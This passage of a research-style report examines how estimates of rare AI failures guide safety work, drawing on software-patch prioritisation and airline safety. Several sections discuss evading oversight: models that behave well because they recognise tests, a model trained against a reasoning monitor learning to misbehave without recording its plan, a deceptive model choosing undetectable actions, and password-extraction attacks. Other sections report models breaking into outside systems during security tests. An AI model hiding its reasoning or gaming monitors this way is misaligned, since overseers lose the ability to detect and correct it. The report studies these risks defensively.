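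Developers' safety frameworks and European policy rely more on limits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability at which the company requires stronger safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk they identify. Companies usually have to define these criteria as tiers of model capability, though they can use estimates of risk too. They apply the criteria with a safety margin and decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable before they proceed. The overall judgement is necessary because many individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one, as minor faults can in a nuclear plant.

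Limits can also lead a developer to use effort inefficiently. In the invented example, the chance of at least one hospital shutdown over a billion uses is 9.5%. Training the model to meet a limit of 5% would take about 33 months, but the month of access controls in the earlier example would halve the risk and bring the chance down to 4.9%. If the limit were 4.5%, the developer would need about four months of training on top of the access controls, which would remove about 40,000 units of expected harm. Four months of work on false claims and destroyed files would remove about 64,000 units.

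The developer can use both approaches by meeting the limits first and then minimising expected harm with the remaining effort. With the 5% limit, it would spend one month on access controls and have nine left. To minimise expected harm, it would then spend about 3.1 months on false claims and 5.9 on destroyed files, with no further work on the shutdown. If the developer can't meet a limit with the effort available, it should restrict what the agent can do or not release the agent.

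## What happens when a model is trained to lower the measured probability

Whether a developer ranks its failure modes or sets a limit for each, it will want to train the model to lower an estimate and then measure again. RareTrap's search collects bad responses and the prompts that produced them, and Eshra and colleagues suggest using these as training examples. The developer can keep some out of training to check that the fault doesn't return. Eshra and colleagues did not run this loop of training and measuring, and there are several reasons to trust the estimate made after training less than the one made before.

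Part of the fall in measured probability may have nothing to do with training. Because of the optimiser's curse, the highest of ten noisy estimates can easily be six times too high. A developer who picks that failure mode, trains on it and measures again would typically see a sixfold fall even if the training did nothing. Measuring the chosen failure mode a second time before training starts would avoid this mistake.

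The second estimate also concerns a rarer event. In RareTrap, each tenfold fall in probability adds another stage of 900 runs, so a measurement that took 2,800 runs would take about 4,600 if the probability fell a hundredfold. The extra runs take little compute, but successful training may push the probability below the range in which Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates.

The training examples may cover only one form of the failure. When GPT-5.4 reached the limit of 20,000 tokens, it had nearly always used them all on hidden reasoning, and the user would have received no reply. Training on these cases might teach the model to stop reasoning sooner about gibberish without shortening overlong visible replies, which could be the larger problem with ordinary prompts.

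### Failures that the estimator can't see

Suppose a failure occurs ten times in a million uses. An estimator correctly measures the kinds of failure behind nine of those ten but misses the kind behind the tenth. Its estimate is nine in a million, which is close enough for almost any purpose. The developer then trains the model on the failures the estimator found.

| Cut in the visible part | Estimate, per million uses | True rate, per million uses | Fall in the true rate | Estimate too low by |
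|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 | None | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 0.09 | 1.09 | 9.2 times | 12 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.009 | 1.009 | 9.9 times | 112 times |

After a hundredfold cut in the visible part, the estimate has fallen 100 times and the true rate about nine times. An estimate that was roughly right is now 12 times too low, although the estimator works exactly as it did before. If v is the visible share and training cuts that share by a factor of c, the true rate falls by a factor of

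1 / (v/c + 1 − v),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − v). With 90% of the failures visible, no amount of training on them can make the failure more than ten times rarer.

The allocation rule would then move effort away too soon. Suppose each failure does 100 units of harm and the developer expects a billion uses. After the hundredfold cut, the estimated harm is 9,000 units and the true harm is 109,000. If work removes the remaining harm at the same rate as for destroyed files in the invented example (k = 0.3), the first month seems to be worth about 2,700 units but is worth about 32,700. In that example, a month was worth about 18,400 units at the margin, so the developer would stop work on a problem that still deserved some. However, someone would first have to find the hidden failures, and if that lowered k below about 0.17, stopping would be right.

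The table assumes that training does not change the rate of hidden failures. If a hundredfold cut in the visible part also made the hidden part ten times rarer, the true rate would fall by a factor of 53 and would be only about twice the estimate. If the hidden part doubled instead, the true rate would fall by a factor of less than five and would be 23 times the estimate. The hidden part could double if one failure replaces another. For example, an agent that has learned not to delete photographs but is still told to free up space might overwrite them more often.

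So the value of the loop depends mainly on how far training on known failures generalises to unknown ones, and the evidence is not encouraging. Wu and Hilton note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that training against the failures found by one search method generally gives weak protection against those found by another. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that large gains on one benchmark for hidden instructions hardly carried over to a related one.

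### Minimising an estimated probability

Wu and Hilton also propose training a model directly on the estimate. If the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's weights, the developer can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the estimate and adjust the weights to lower it.

Training a model to lower a probability estimated by importance sampling is nearly the same as *adversarial training*, which developers already use: they search for inputs that make the model fail, then train on them. Only failing inputs add to the estimate, so only they provide a training signal. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on. Wu and Hilton conclude that minimising an estimated probability generalises adversarial training, since other estimators would give other training methods.

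An estimator that uses the model's internal activity would not need an example of the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a simple version. It represents the inputs by a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ, and it approximates the activity in each layer of the network by another bell curve. At the end it reads off the probability that a "catastrophe detector" would flag the model's action. The developer looks for the μ and Σ that make this probability as high as possible and trains the model's weights, θ, to bring it down:

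minimise over θ the maximum over μ and Σ of P̂(catastrophe; θ, μ, Σ).

Here the red team searches for a population of inputs in which failures are likely, rather than the usual single inputs that cause a failure. It doesn't have to find any particular failing input.

The main reason to train a model to lower the measured probability is that this might defend against models that behave well in training because they expect to be caught otherwise. Such a model will occasionally mistake a test for real use. If it does so once in a trillion inputs, a red team will almost certainly never see it, but an estimator might still detect the risk. The estimate wouldn't have to be accurate. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic plans are too complex for a well-behaved model to produce by accident, so any noticeable probability would suggest that the model sometimes produces them deliberately.

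It makes a similar argument about a model that guards a diamond and could fool the cameras after a theft. The detector may catch skilled tampering only once in a trillion attempts, but training could still lower the probability of the tampering it catches (the visible part in the earlier table). This protects the diamond only if the same training also reduces the tampering the detector misses (the hidden part).

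The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the estimates could fail to distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one. Its detector would probably be a weaker AI model with extra time, the ability to question the stronger model, and permission to run experiments. A small chance of recognising each catastrophic action would be enough to tell the two kinds of model apart. But if a deceptive model could identify actions that had no chance of detection, it could choose those and keep its estimated risk at zero. The estimates for the two kinds of model would also look alike if odd inputs made the detector flag harmless actions more often than deceptive models slip up.

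Other blind spots concern the inputs. A model might misbehave only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to publish one day, and a red team that can't solve the puzzle can't build that input. Adding random noise to the training inputs would broaden the population enough to include it in principle, but most of the dangerous inputs in that population would be ones no user would ever send.

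The estimator's approximations can fail too. In one of the Alignment Research Center's examples, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no value from the input, computes the same value again in the next layer, and checks whether the two match, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time can't follow the calculation, so it treats the values as independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%. If a harmful action required 20 different checks of this kind, the estimate would be about one in a million, even though the model took the action every time. Training could lower an estimate like this by making the model's calculations harder for the estimator to follow, without making the action rarer.

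For this reason among others, the Alignment Research Center calls layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly to explain the problem.

There is some evidence that optimising an estimate can improve the real quantity. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, trained small networks on a simple algorithmic task. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves a network's top answer unchanged, so accuracy gives no indication of which way to adjust them, and researchers normally train on a substitute called cross-entropy loss. Wu instead trained on an estimate of accuracy calculated from the network's structure, and this often gave better accuracy than training on cross-entropy. But Wu could check by sampling whether the estimate had gone wrong, which a developer training against a one-in-a-billion failure could not do because the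 failure would almost never appear in a sample.

Wu is more cautious about training on honeypots, realistic test situations that tempt a model to misbehave. Such training might improve the model's aims, or it might only make the model better at telling tests from real use. In the second case, the measured probability would fall without any drop in the real one. This worry is practical because GPT-5.2 already recognised nearly all of OpenAI's conventional tests as tests.

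### Training a model to be predictable

Training can also aim to make an estimate accurate instead of low. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, do this for the Gumbel-tail forecast, which fits a line to the highest risk scores in a small test and extends it to a larger deployment. They first work out where the forecast's errors come from. For a test of M inputs and a deployment of N, the forecast for the worst deployment input minus the score it actually gets is

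error = T + C − G + a remainder.

T comes from the random positions of the top test scores, and it would exist even if the tail followed the line exactly. It is positive on average for almost any realistic settings. When the forecast uses the ten highest scores and the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, it is too high by about as much as the worst score would rise if the deployment were 4.6 times larger. For a deployment 1,000 times the size of the test, the figure is 9.6. This helps explain why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues tended to be too high, and more so the larger the deployment was relative to the test.

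C reflects the curvature of the tail. The forecast is too high if very high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

G appears when the deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test happened to miss. If that kind makes up a share ε of all inputs, the chance of this is

(1 − ε)^M · [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

In one of their experiments, ε was about 0.15%, with 96 test inputs and 1,920 deployment inputs, so the test was expected to contain about 0.15 dangerous inputs and the deployment about three. The chance that the deployment contained at least one and the test contained none was about 82%. G makes the forecast too low, and it can easily outweigh T. A better curve won't help, because the test scores contain no information about a kind of input that was never tested.

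By the same analysis, ordinary safety training can make the forecast worse. If training lowers the common risks but not the rare one, the fitted line moves down while the worst deployment score stays the same. The table of visible and hidden failures shows the same effect.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model on the forecast's own error. They split a pool of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", fit the line to the first, and add up the squared errors on the highest-scoring inputs of the second:

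L = Σ w_j · (forecast score_j − actual score_j)².

The weights w_j give equal importance to each tenfold increase in deployment size. With a fixed split, the model learned to raise its risk only on the particular inputs in the test, which made the forecast look accurate on that split but not on new ones. Drawing a new random split at every training step solved this.

More seriously, the objective often made models predictable by making many of their risk scores worse. Forecasts normally lean high, so one way to correct them is to raise the real risk to the level of the forecast. In an illustrative run, training made the forecast accurate but made the model slightly more likely to reveal a secret password. Before training, the forecast for the worst prompt was a 35% chance of revealing the password, and the true figure was 93%. After training, both figures were 98%.

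To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum added a *gradient mask*, which discards any part of a training update that would raise the risk on an input. If the forecast for a dangerous input is too low, the most direct way left for training to correct the error is to make the model safer on that input. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour or, in the second experiment, good at its original task.

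Their first experiment was a password game with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a one-word password and an instruction never to reveal it. For each password there were 1,864 moderately difficult attempts to extract it and six much stronger, computer-optimised ones. In each of ten runs, the researchers trained the model on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others.

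Training on the forecast error and ordinary training against leaks both cut the probability of a leak on the worst test prompt by about 40 orders of magnitude. But ordinary training changed the model's responses in unrelated conversations more than 100 times as much as forecast training did. Forecast training also reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, so that typical forecasts were off by a factor of less than two instead of about 57. Ordinary training, a statistical correction of the forecast, and the two combined each reduced the squared error less than 20-fold.

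The benefit was much smaller for Qwen3-8B, a model about 13 times the size. In three runs, the squared forecast error fell only 1.4-fold on average, and typical forecasts were still wrong by a factor of about nine. The gain was smaller partly because the larger model's forecasts were better to begin with. Schwarzer and Niekum lacked the computing budget to compare these runs with ordinary training.

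The second experiment used an agent that had to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. Most grids had no traps, but the rare dangerous ones were full of them. The risk score was regret, meaning how much worse the agent did than the best possible route. Over 30 runs, forecast training cut the worst regret by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training, and the agent also did slightly better on its original grids. Forecast training reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, no better than the 15-fold reduction from ordinary training. With a statistical correction added, the reductions were 52-fold for forecast training and 26-fold for ordinary training.

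These results show that training can change how predictable a model's failures are without making the model less safe. They don't show that a developer can deal with failures it has never found, because the training pool contained the same kinds of rare attack and trap-filled grid as the final test, even though the small test sets did not. A real developer would need examples of the rare failure to train this way.

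The password score is also limited because it measures only the probability that the password is the first token of the reply. A model could score close to zero and still reveal the password in its second sentence or spell it out letter by letter. A fall of 40 orders of magnitude in that score is therefore little evidence of how well the model keeps the secret.

### Kinds of Goodhart failure

These are all cases of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. How to prevent the failure depends on its cause. The mildest cause is noise, as in the optimiser's curse, and repeating the measurement fixes it.

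Selecting for extreme results is more dangerous. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest estimated failure probability. This number is realistic, since the automated researchers of Chen and colleagues produced hundreds of versions in a week. Suppose also that the true probabilities vary between versions with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, and that the estimates have bell-shaped errors with the same standard deviation. The chosen version's estimated failure probability will typically be about 200 times lower than average, while its true probability will be about 14 times lower. Choosing by the estimate therefore still helps a great deal, even though the estimate exaggerates the improvement.

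Suppose that in 1% of the versions, training has moved the failure to where the estimator misses it, making the estimate too low by a further factor of 10,000. The developer will almost certainly choose one of these ten versions. It will typically look more than 100,000 times safer than average but actually be about 3.5 times safer. A few enormous errors therefore do much more damage than many moderate ones, and the danger grows with the number of versions because a larger search is more likely to include a version with an enormous error.

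A measure can also fail because the developer lowers the number without changing what causes the harm. Eshra and colleagues count a response as over-long if it reaches 20,000 tokens. If a developer cut off every response at 19,999 tokens, the measured probability would drop to zero, but nearly all the wasted computing would continue. A better estimator would not help, because zero would be the correct probability of reaching 20,000 tokens. The developer would have to measure the wasted computing more directly, such as by the total computing time that long responses use.

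In the worst case, people or the model itself benefit from the gap between the measured probability and the actual one. People looking for jailbreaks will move to whatever the test leaves out. A model can also learn to exploit the gap if training rewards it for satisfying a monitor. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 sessions, and a monitor that reads its reasoning flags the 90 in which the model writes down its plan. The developer then trains the model to avoid being flagged. In 60 of those sessions the model learns to behave properly, and in the other 30 it learns to misbehave without writing down its plan. The monitor now flags nothing, but the model still misbehaves in 40 sessions, including 30 that the monitor would have flagged before the training.

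A developer can avoid this by training against the misbehaviour in some other way and using the monitor only for measurement. The developer then gives up an easy source of training data. It also has to avoid using the monitor to choose between finished versions, because that puts the same pressure on the model more slowly.

### When staff are judged by the number

An organisation can also lower the measured probability without changing the model. A team whose success depends on reducing a tail probability can choose how to measure it. For example, severe repetition in Qwen3.8-27B looked 56 times rarer after a one-line settings change replaced the surrogate, the second model that supplies RareTrap's prompts. A stricter severity threshold or a more lenient judge would also lower the estimate.

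None of this requires dishonesty. A team that sees an alarming estimate will look hard for mistakes in the judge or the test inputs, and there usually are some. It will look less hard when the estimate is low. If it corrects only the mistakes that make the estimate too high, each correction will lower the estimate.

The allocation rule can add to the pressure. A team gains staff while its estimate is high and gains credit when the estimate falls, so it benefits if the first measurement is strict and the second lenient. A team may also focus on failures that the estimator detects, because work on hidden ones would leave its estimate unchanged, or raise it if the work made them detectable. In the earlier example, finding the hidden failures would be the most useful work anyone had done on the problem, but it would raise the team's estimate from 0.09 to 1.09 per million.

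A developer can reduce these incentives by having another group set the inputs, judge and threshold before training begins, and by giving credit for finding failures as well as removing them. If the definition has to change later, the group can measure the old and new models under both definitions, so that nobody mistakes a change of definition for a change in the model. This doubles the number of measurements.

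### Checks that training has not touched

Before training, the developer can try to find out what share of a failure's instances its estimator detects. Suppose a different method, which finds instances roughly in proportion to how often they occur, finds 50, and the estimator would have detected 45 of them. The detectable share is then about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. Training on the detectable part alone could make the failure at most ten times rarer, though given the uncertainty that limit could be anywhere from five to 30 times. A developer could decline to assume a larger reduction until other evidence supports it. If both methods miss the same instances, the detectable share will look larger than it is.

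A *held-out estimator*, which the developer keeps out of training and uses only to check the result, provides some of that other evidence. Suppose a second estimator detects every failure that the first one does, plus half of those it misses. Before training, the two would give 9 and 9.5 per million, which any developer would take as agreement. After the hundredfold cut, they would give 0.09 and 0.59. The second estimate is still too low, but the sevenfold disagreement is a clear warning. Running both estimators after training can therefore be worthwhile even if they agreed closely before it.

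The check loses its value if the developer uses it too often. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer keeps training new versions until one passes, and the results are independent, an unsafe version will more likely than not pass within 14 attempts. The developer can limit the number of attempts or keep several estimators in reserve, but each reserve estimator costs money to build, and the developer can't use it to improve the model while it is held back.

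Testing on new inputs guards against a model that has learned the old ones. Schwarzer and Niekum's random splits stop the model from memorising a split, but they all come from a single pool and can't reveal a danger that is missing from it. To find such a danger, the developer needs inputs from another source, and it also has to test the old model on them because they may be easier. With RareTrap, the developer could measure repetition with two surrogates and train on prompts from only one. If the probability fell a hundredfold with the first surrogate and barely at all with the second, the training has mostly taught the model to handle the first surrogate's kind of gibberish.

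Direct sampling on new inputs is affordable for failures that are rare but not extremely rare. If the true rate after training is 1.09 per million, three million new runs have about a 96% chance of producing at least one failure, compared with about 24% if the estimate of 0.09 per million is right. At a tenth of a cent per run, the test would cost about $3,000. It works only if the new inputs include the hidden kind of failure and the judge recognises it, so it makes sense for people to check a sample of the responses the judge passed.

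Using outside evaluators removes the incentive to find a low estimate. They can run RareTrap on their own, but they usually need the developer's cooperation for importance sampling and for methods based on the model's internal activity. Their method also has to be independent, because an outside group that uses the developer's judge and test inputs will repeat the developer's mistakes.

Only traffic after release contains exactly the inputs that matter. The developer can release the model gradually and look for failures in, say, the first three million uses. In the example, it would expect about three failures totalling about 330 units of harm, compared with 109,000 units over a billion uses. If the judge can no longer recognise the failures that remain, the developer will need evidence that doesn't depend on the judge, such as user complaints or files that people had to restore from backups.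 None of this would work for the hospital shutdown, which happens once in 10 billion uses. A gradual release would almost certainly end without one, so the developer would not record a shutdown until after the harm it was trying to prevent had happened.

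## Where risk estimates already guide safety work, and with what results

An AI developer that uses risk estimates to divide up its safety work may wait years to learn whether it chose well, because the failures it most wants to prevent are rare. People in software security and airline safety have a longer record of using risk estimates to choose what to fix and then counting the attacks or deaths that followed.

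### Choosing which software flaws to patch

Public databases list more than 318,000 known software and hardware flaws, far more than any organisation could fix. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, cite research finding that attackers had exploited about 5% of flaws, while companies fixed about 16% of theirs each month. That rate would be enough to fix the exploited flaws if companies knew which ones they were. Fixing the wrong ones wastes effort, because a company has to test each patch to check that it doesn't break other software.

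Many companies rank software flaws by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. EPSS uses a machine-learning model trained on recorded attacks and updates its scores every day. In the allocation rule, EPSS estimates p and CVSS is a rough guide to h.

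Security specialists judge a patching policy by its effort (the share of all flaws selected for fixing), coverage (the share of exploited flaws selected) and efficiency (the share of selected flaws that are exploited). *Introducing EPSS v4*, published in March 2025 by Empirical Security, the company that maintains EPSS, compares two policies on about 239,000 flaws.

| Policy | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
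|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS scores | 6% | About the same | 47% |

The EPSS policy requires about 14,000 fixes, compared with 121,000 for the severity policy. A company that fixed half of all flaws at random would cover about half of the exploited ones, so the severity policy did only about 1.5 times as well as chance, while the EPSS policy did about 12 times as well. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for the previous version of EPSS, which reached 82% coverage with 7.3% effort, compared with 58.1% effort for the severity policy.

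Version 5 of EPSS came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 on a measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The announcement does not report how much coverage the new version gives for a fixed amount of effort.

All these results come from people who built EPSS, and they count a flaw as exploited only if their data partners recorded an attack. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran an independent test in *Ties at the Top*. They took flaws published between mid-March and December 2025 and reconstructed the scores each had 30 days after publication. They used each scoring system to select the same number of flaws, then counted how many of these the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added to its catalogue of known exploited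 flaws in the next 180 days. They left out flaws already in the catalogue, and repeated the test for flaws published in the first three months of 2026.

| Period and budget | Flaws chosen | Later listed as exploited | Caught by CVSS (possible range) | Caught by EPSS | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1% | 384 | 40 | 5 (3–9) | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2025, 5% | 1,919 | 40 | 5 (3–9) | 16 | 2 |
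| 2025, 10% | 3,837 | 40 | 9 (3–9) | 20 | 4 |
| Early 2026, 1% | 152 | 11 | 1 (1) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Early 2026, 5% | 758 | 11 | 4 (1–5) | 3 | 0.6 |
| Early 2026, 10% | 1,515 | 11 | 5 (1–5) | 3 | 1.1 |

The CVSS results are given as ranges because many flaws tie. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, which allows at most 101 values, so thousands of flaws get the same score. With a 5% budget in 2025, 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8, but only 1,678 of the 1,919 places were available for them. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places with the earliest published flaws, but a different tie-breaking rule could have caught between three and nine exploited flaws. Raising the budget from 1% to 5% caught no more exploited flaws. An AI developer that rated the severity of its failure modes from 1 to 5 would have even larger ties.

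With a 5% budget in 2025, EPSS caught more exploited flaws than the other system, however ties were broken. In early 2026, one system caught three of 11 exploited flaws and the other caught four, a difference too small to favour either. Even in 2025, 21 of the 40 exploited flaws were on neither list. Fixing every flaw on either list would have meant 3,570 fixes to catch 19 exploited flaws, about what EPSS achieved alone with a 10% budget.

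EPSS did much worse here than in its makers' test, covering 40% of exploited flaws at 5% effort, compared with about 75% at 6%. The two tests define exploitation differently, but the age of the flaws probably matters too. The makers' partners see attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month, more than twice the number published per month in early 2026, so most of the attacked flaws must be older. Predicting that attackers will keep using an old flaw is easier than picking out a new one before CISA lists it. An AI developer faces the harder kind of prediction whenever a new model brings new kinds of failure.

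But estimates can improve quickly as evidence arrives. For one flaw published on 19 December 2025, the EPSS probability rose from 3.5% after a week to 63.8% after 30 days. Its severity score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 over the same period, because a different assessor had since published a rating and the researchers' rules gave that rating priority. The lower score took the flaw off the severity list. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue in March.

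### What critics of exploit prediction say

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, checked the EPSS history of all 1,226 flaws then in CISA's catalogue. Only 19.9% had reached a probability of 50% or more in any monthly record before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score by then. The low probabilities are a weak argument against using EPSS to rank flaws, because a flaw with a 10% chance of attack can deserve immediate work if most others have a chance near zero. Jacobs and colleagues reached 82% coverage with a cut-off of only 8.8%.

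Koscinski and colleagues also looked at 600 Microsoft flaws, of which 13 were in the catalogue. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of at least 7, while EPSS gave nine of them a probability below 10% and had no score for three. But CVSS also put more than half of all 600 flaws in its top three bands, so a team that followed it would have fixed most of the flaws to catch most of the exploited ones.

A more serious objection is that EPSS misses many flaws even at low cut-offs. The security blog SCADA StrangeLove (2025) examined 245 flaws from the catalogue and found that fixing everything with an EPSS probability of at least 1% would have caught only about a third of them. About 17% had no score at the time of the decision, which in practice has the same effect as a low score. AI developers make the same mistake if they enter zero for a failure mode they have barely tested. The blog concludes that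 EPSS works well for attacks that become visible on a large scale and much less well for quiet, targeted ones. If estimates of rare, severe AI failures have a similar weakness, it will matter most for deliberate or unusual failures, which are often the ones that worry developers most.

Part of the problem is what counts as an attack. According to CERT/CC (2022), a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, version 2 of EPSS apparently counted a flaw as exploited when a detection rule was triggered on the network of someone who shared data with one of two security companies. Only about 10% of flaws had such a rule, so the other 90% could never count as exploited. The networks probably belonged mostly to ordinary offices, and CERT/CC advised against relying on the scores for industrial equipment in factories or hospitals. An EPSS probability therefore depends on which networks are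 monitored and what counts as exploitation, just as a tail probability depends on a population and a judge.

Version 4 added data on malicious software and attacks detected on individual computers, which should reduce the blind spots. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a post comparing versions 3 and 4, shows that the same cut-off now requires a different amount of work, probably because of the new data. A company that kept a fixed rule, such as fixing everything above 10%, would have had a different workload after the update.

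Cyentia's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* replies to critics on behalf of people who worked on EPSS. It argues that the KEV catalogue and EPSS will disagree because people probably check each flaw once before adding it to the catalogue, while EPSS learns from which attacks its partners see and when. Flaws in the catalogue with low scores are also more likely to require an attacker to already have access to the machine. These points explain the disagreement, but they don't make EPSS any more useful to a company whose attackers use methods the partners can't see.

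Mell and Spring advise against using EPSS alone, because it does not use past attacks on a flaw as an input and so its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited. As a partial remedy, they suggest taking the highest of three numbers: the EPSS probability, an estimate of the chance that someone has already exploited the flaw (calculated from its past EPSS scores), and 1 if the flaw is in a catalogue of known exploited flaws. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule, so that it never neglects a failure users have already experienced because of a low estimate.

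This evidence doesn't show that companies using EPSS suffer fewer break-ins. The tests measure how many exploited flaws a policy would have covered, and they treat every flaw as equally harmful and equally expensive to fix. CERT/CC said in 2022 that it knew of no good public source for the cost of fixing a flaw. AI developers similarly lack good data on k, the rate at which work reduces a risk.

### How US airlines chose their safety improvements

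In August 1996, the US government set up a commission in response to a crisis in airline safety. In February 1997, the commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which brings together government and industry, was founded that year and adopted a similar goal.

Slides published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describe how CAST chose its improvements. Analysis teams studied accidents, and implementation teams proposed fixes and assessed whether they were feasible. Another group then estimated how effective each proposal would be and what resources it would need, and looked for proposals that worked well together. It combined the best ones into a prioritized package, and could send proposals back for more work. According to the slides, some fixes were much more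 effective than others.

The reasoning is close to a calculation of expected harm. In an invented example, crashes into mountains or other high ground account for 30% of the risk of death, and a cockpit warning would prevent 60% of them, cutting the total risk by 18%. A training course that prevented 10% of accidents of every kind would cut it by 10%, so the warning should come first if the two cost the same. CAST compares packages of projects rather than ranking failure modes, so its method can account for one fix helping with several kinds of accident.

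CAST also uses estimates to decide what to study. Another set of ICAO slides plots risks by their severity and the number of years until an accident is likely, with a mark at one accident in 20 years. CAST studies the more pressing risks and only monitors the others. Eshra and colleagues propose using estimated probability in much the same way for AI.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, reports in *Out Front on Airline Safety* that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Sources differ on how much of this was due to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* repeats CAST's own claim that the fall came from putting the most promising improvements into practice. The FAA credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, attributes the good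 record only partly to investment in the right improvements.

None of these accounts estimates how much each cause contributed to the fall in risk. For example, if new aircraft and regulations alone would have halved the risk, CAST's improvements would have cut the remaining risk by about two-thirds. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, because the campaign began after a bad period and fatal airline crashes are rare enough that their rate varies a lot by chance.

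Even with a precise figure for CAST's improvements, we would not know how much the scoring contributed, because experienced pilots and engineers might have picked most of the same fixes without estimating anything. To find out, someone would have to compare fixes chosen by score with fixes chosen another way, as Martinuz and Ceravolo did for software. Airline safety improved a great deal while a programme using risk estimates was running, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than the software tests.

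CAST's approach changed as airlines became safer. The FAA says the traditional common causes of accidents have almost disappeared, so CAST now looks for emerging risks in shared safety data, including problems that airline staff report voluntarily. It set a further goal of halving the risk between 2010 and 2025. Minor incidents are common enough to study when crashes are too rare, but relying on them to prevent crashes requires assuming that the two share causes.

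### Why the record may not carry over to AI

Software security has many outcomes to learn from. Martinuz and Ceravolo got a clear answer from 40 exploited flaws but not from 11. If a hospital shutdown occurs once in 10 billion uses, observing even 11 cases would take about 110 billion uses, and each case would be a disaster. A developer could use common failures to compare methods of dividing effort, but would then have to assume that the best method for those is also best for rare ones.

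Software flaws are also more stable than AI failures. A flaw in a given version stays the same until someone patches it, and Empirical Security says that version 3 of EPSS became only slightly less accurate over two years. OpenAI released the four models in its deployment study within eight months, and each could have had different failures. By the time a developer had collected enough outcomes to judge its estimates for one model, most users might have moved to the next.

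Patches also usually remove the flaw they target, so their benefit depends mainly on how likely an attack was and how much damage it would have done. In AI, Chen and colleagues found that the same effort can reduce one failure mode far more than another. Ranking by probability could therefore work well for patches but badly for AI failures, even if the probabilities were equally accurate.

EPSS's makers can regularly check its scores by recording them on one day, waiting 30 days and seeing which flaws attackers exploited. OpenAI has begun to do something similar by comparing its forecasts with the behaviour of released models. The comparison covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour in chat, and only those common enough to appear in the replayed conversations.

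### What AI developers say they do

OpenAI says it has used findings from deployment simulation to identify blind spots in its other tests and to inform mitigations and release decisions. It doesn't name a mitigation that it chose because of an estimate, or say that it moved staff or computing power from one failure mode to another. In a simulation of its employees' coding work, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. That finding could have redirected safety work, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

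The clearest success OpenAI reports is that its automated search of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before release. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour the company identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. Finding a failure mode is useful because no one can rank it until they know it exists. The estimate of how often calculator hacking would occur was much less useful, since it was 21 times too low for GPT-5.4.

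OpenAI acknowledges that such errors limit the use of its estimates. If a method is known to be badly wrong occasionally, staff can't tell whether a large predicted rise in some misbehaviour is real or a fault in the simulation. When OpenAI published the study in June 2026, it was still using its Challenging Prompts for release decisions, although those prompts gave a misleading order for violence and sexual content.

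In August 2026, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave their automated researchers ten kinds of misbehaviour as targets, all of which people already knew how to measure. That is a sensible way to choose targets for an experiment, but dividing a safety budget this way would neglect rare, severe failures, which tend not to have a benchmark.

Anthropic has also recommended EPSS to security teams, according to Empirical Security. But neither OpenAI's account nor the papers on tail estimates discussed so far give an example of a developer or research institute that uses estimated tail probabilities to allocate its own AI safety work. Some may do so without publishing it, but the proposal has no public track record in AI.

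### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests that were supposed to keep attacks away from real targets.

None of the tail estimates described so far had given a probability for this. Jones and colleagues forecast dangerous instructions and power-seeking answers, Angell and colleagues studied harmful, flattering and false replies, and Eshra and colleagues measured overlong and repetitive text. OpenAI's forecasts for released models covered chat, and its simulation of coding agents came closer but used employees' ordinary work sessions. Li and colleagues' estimate for unseen failures could include a break-in but would not identify it.

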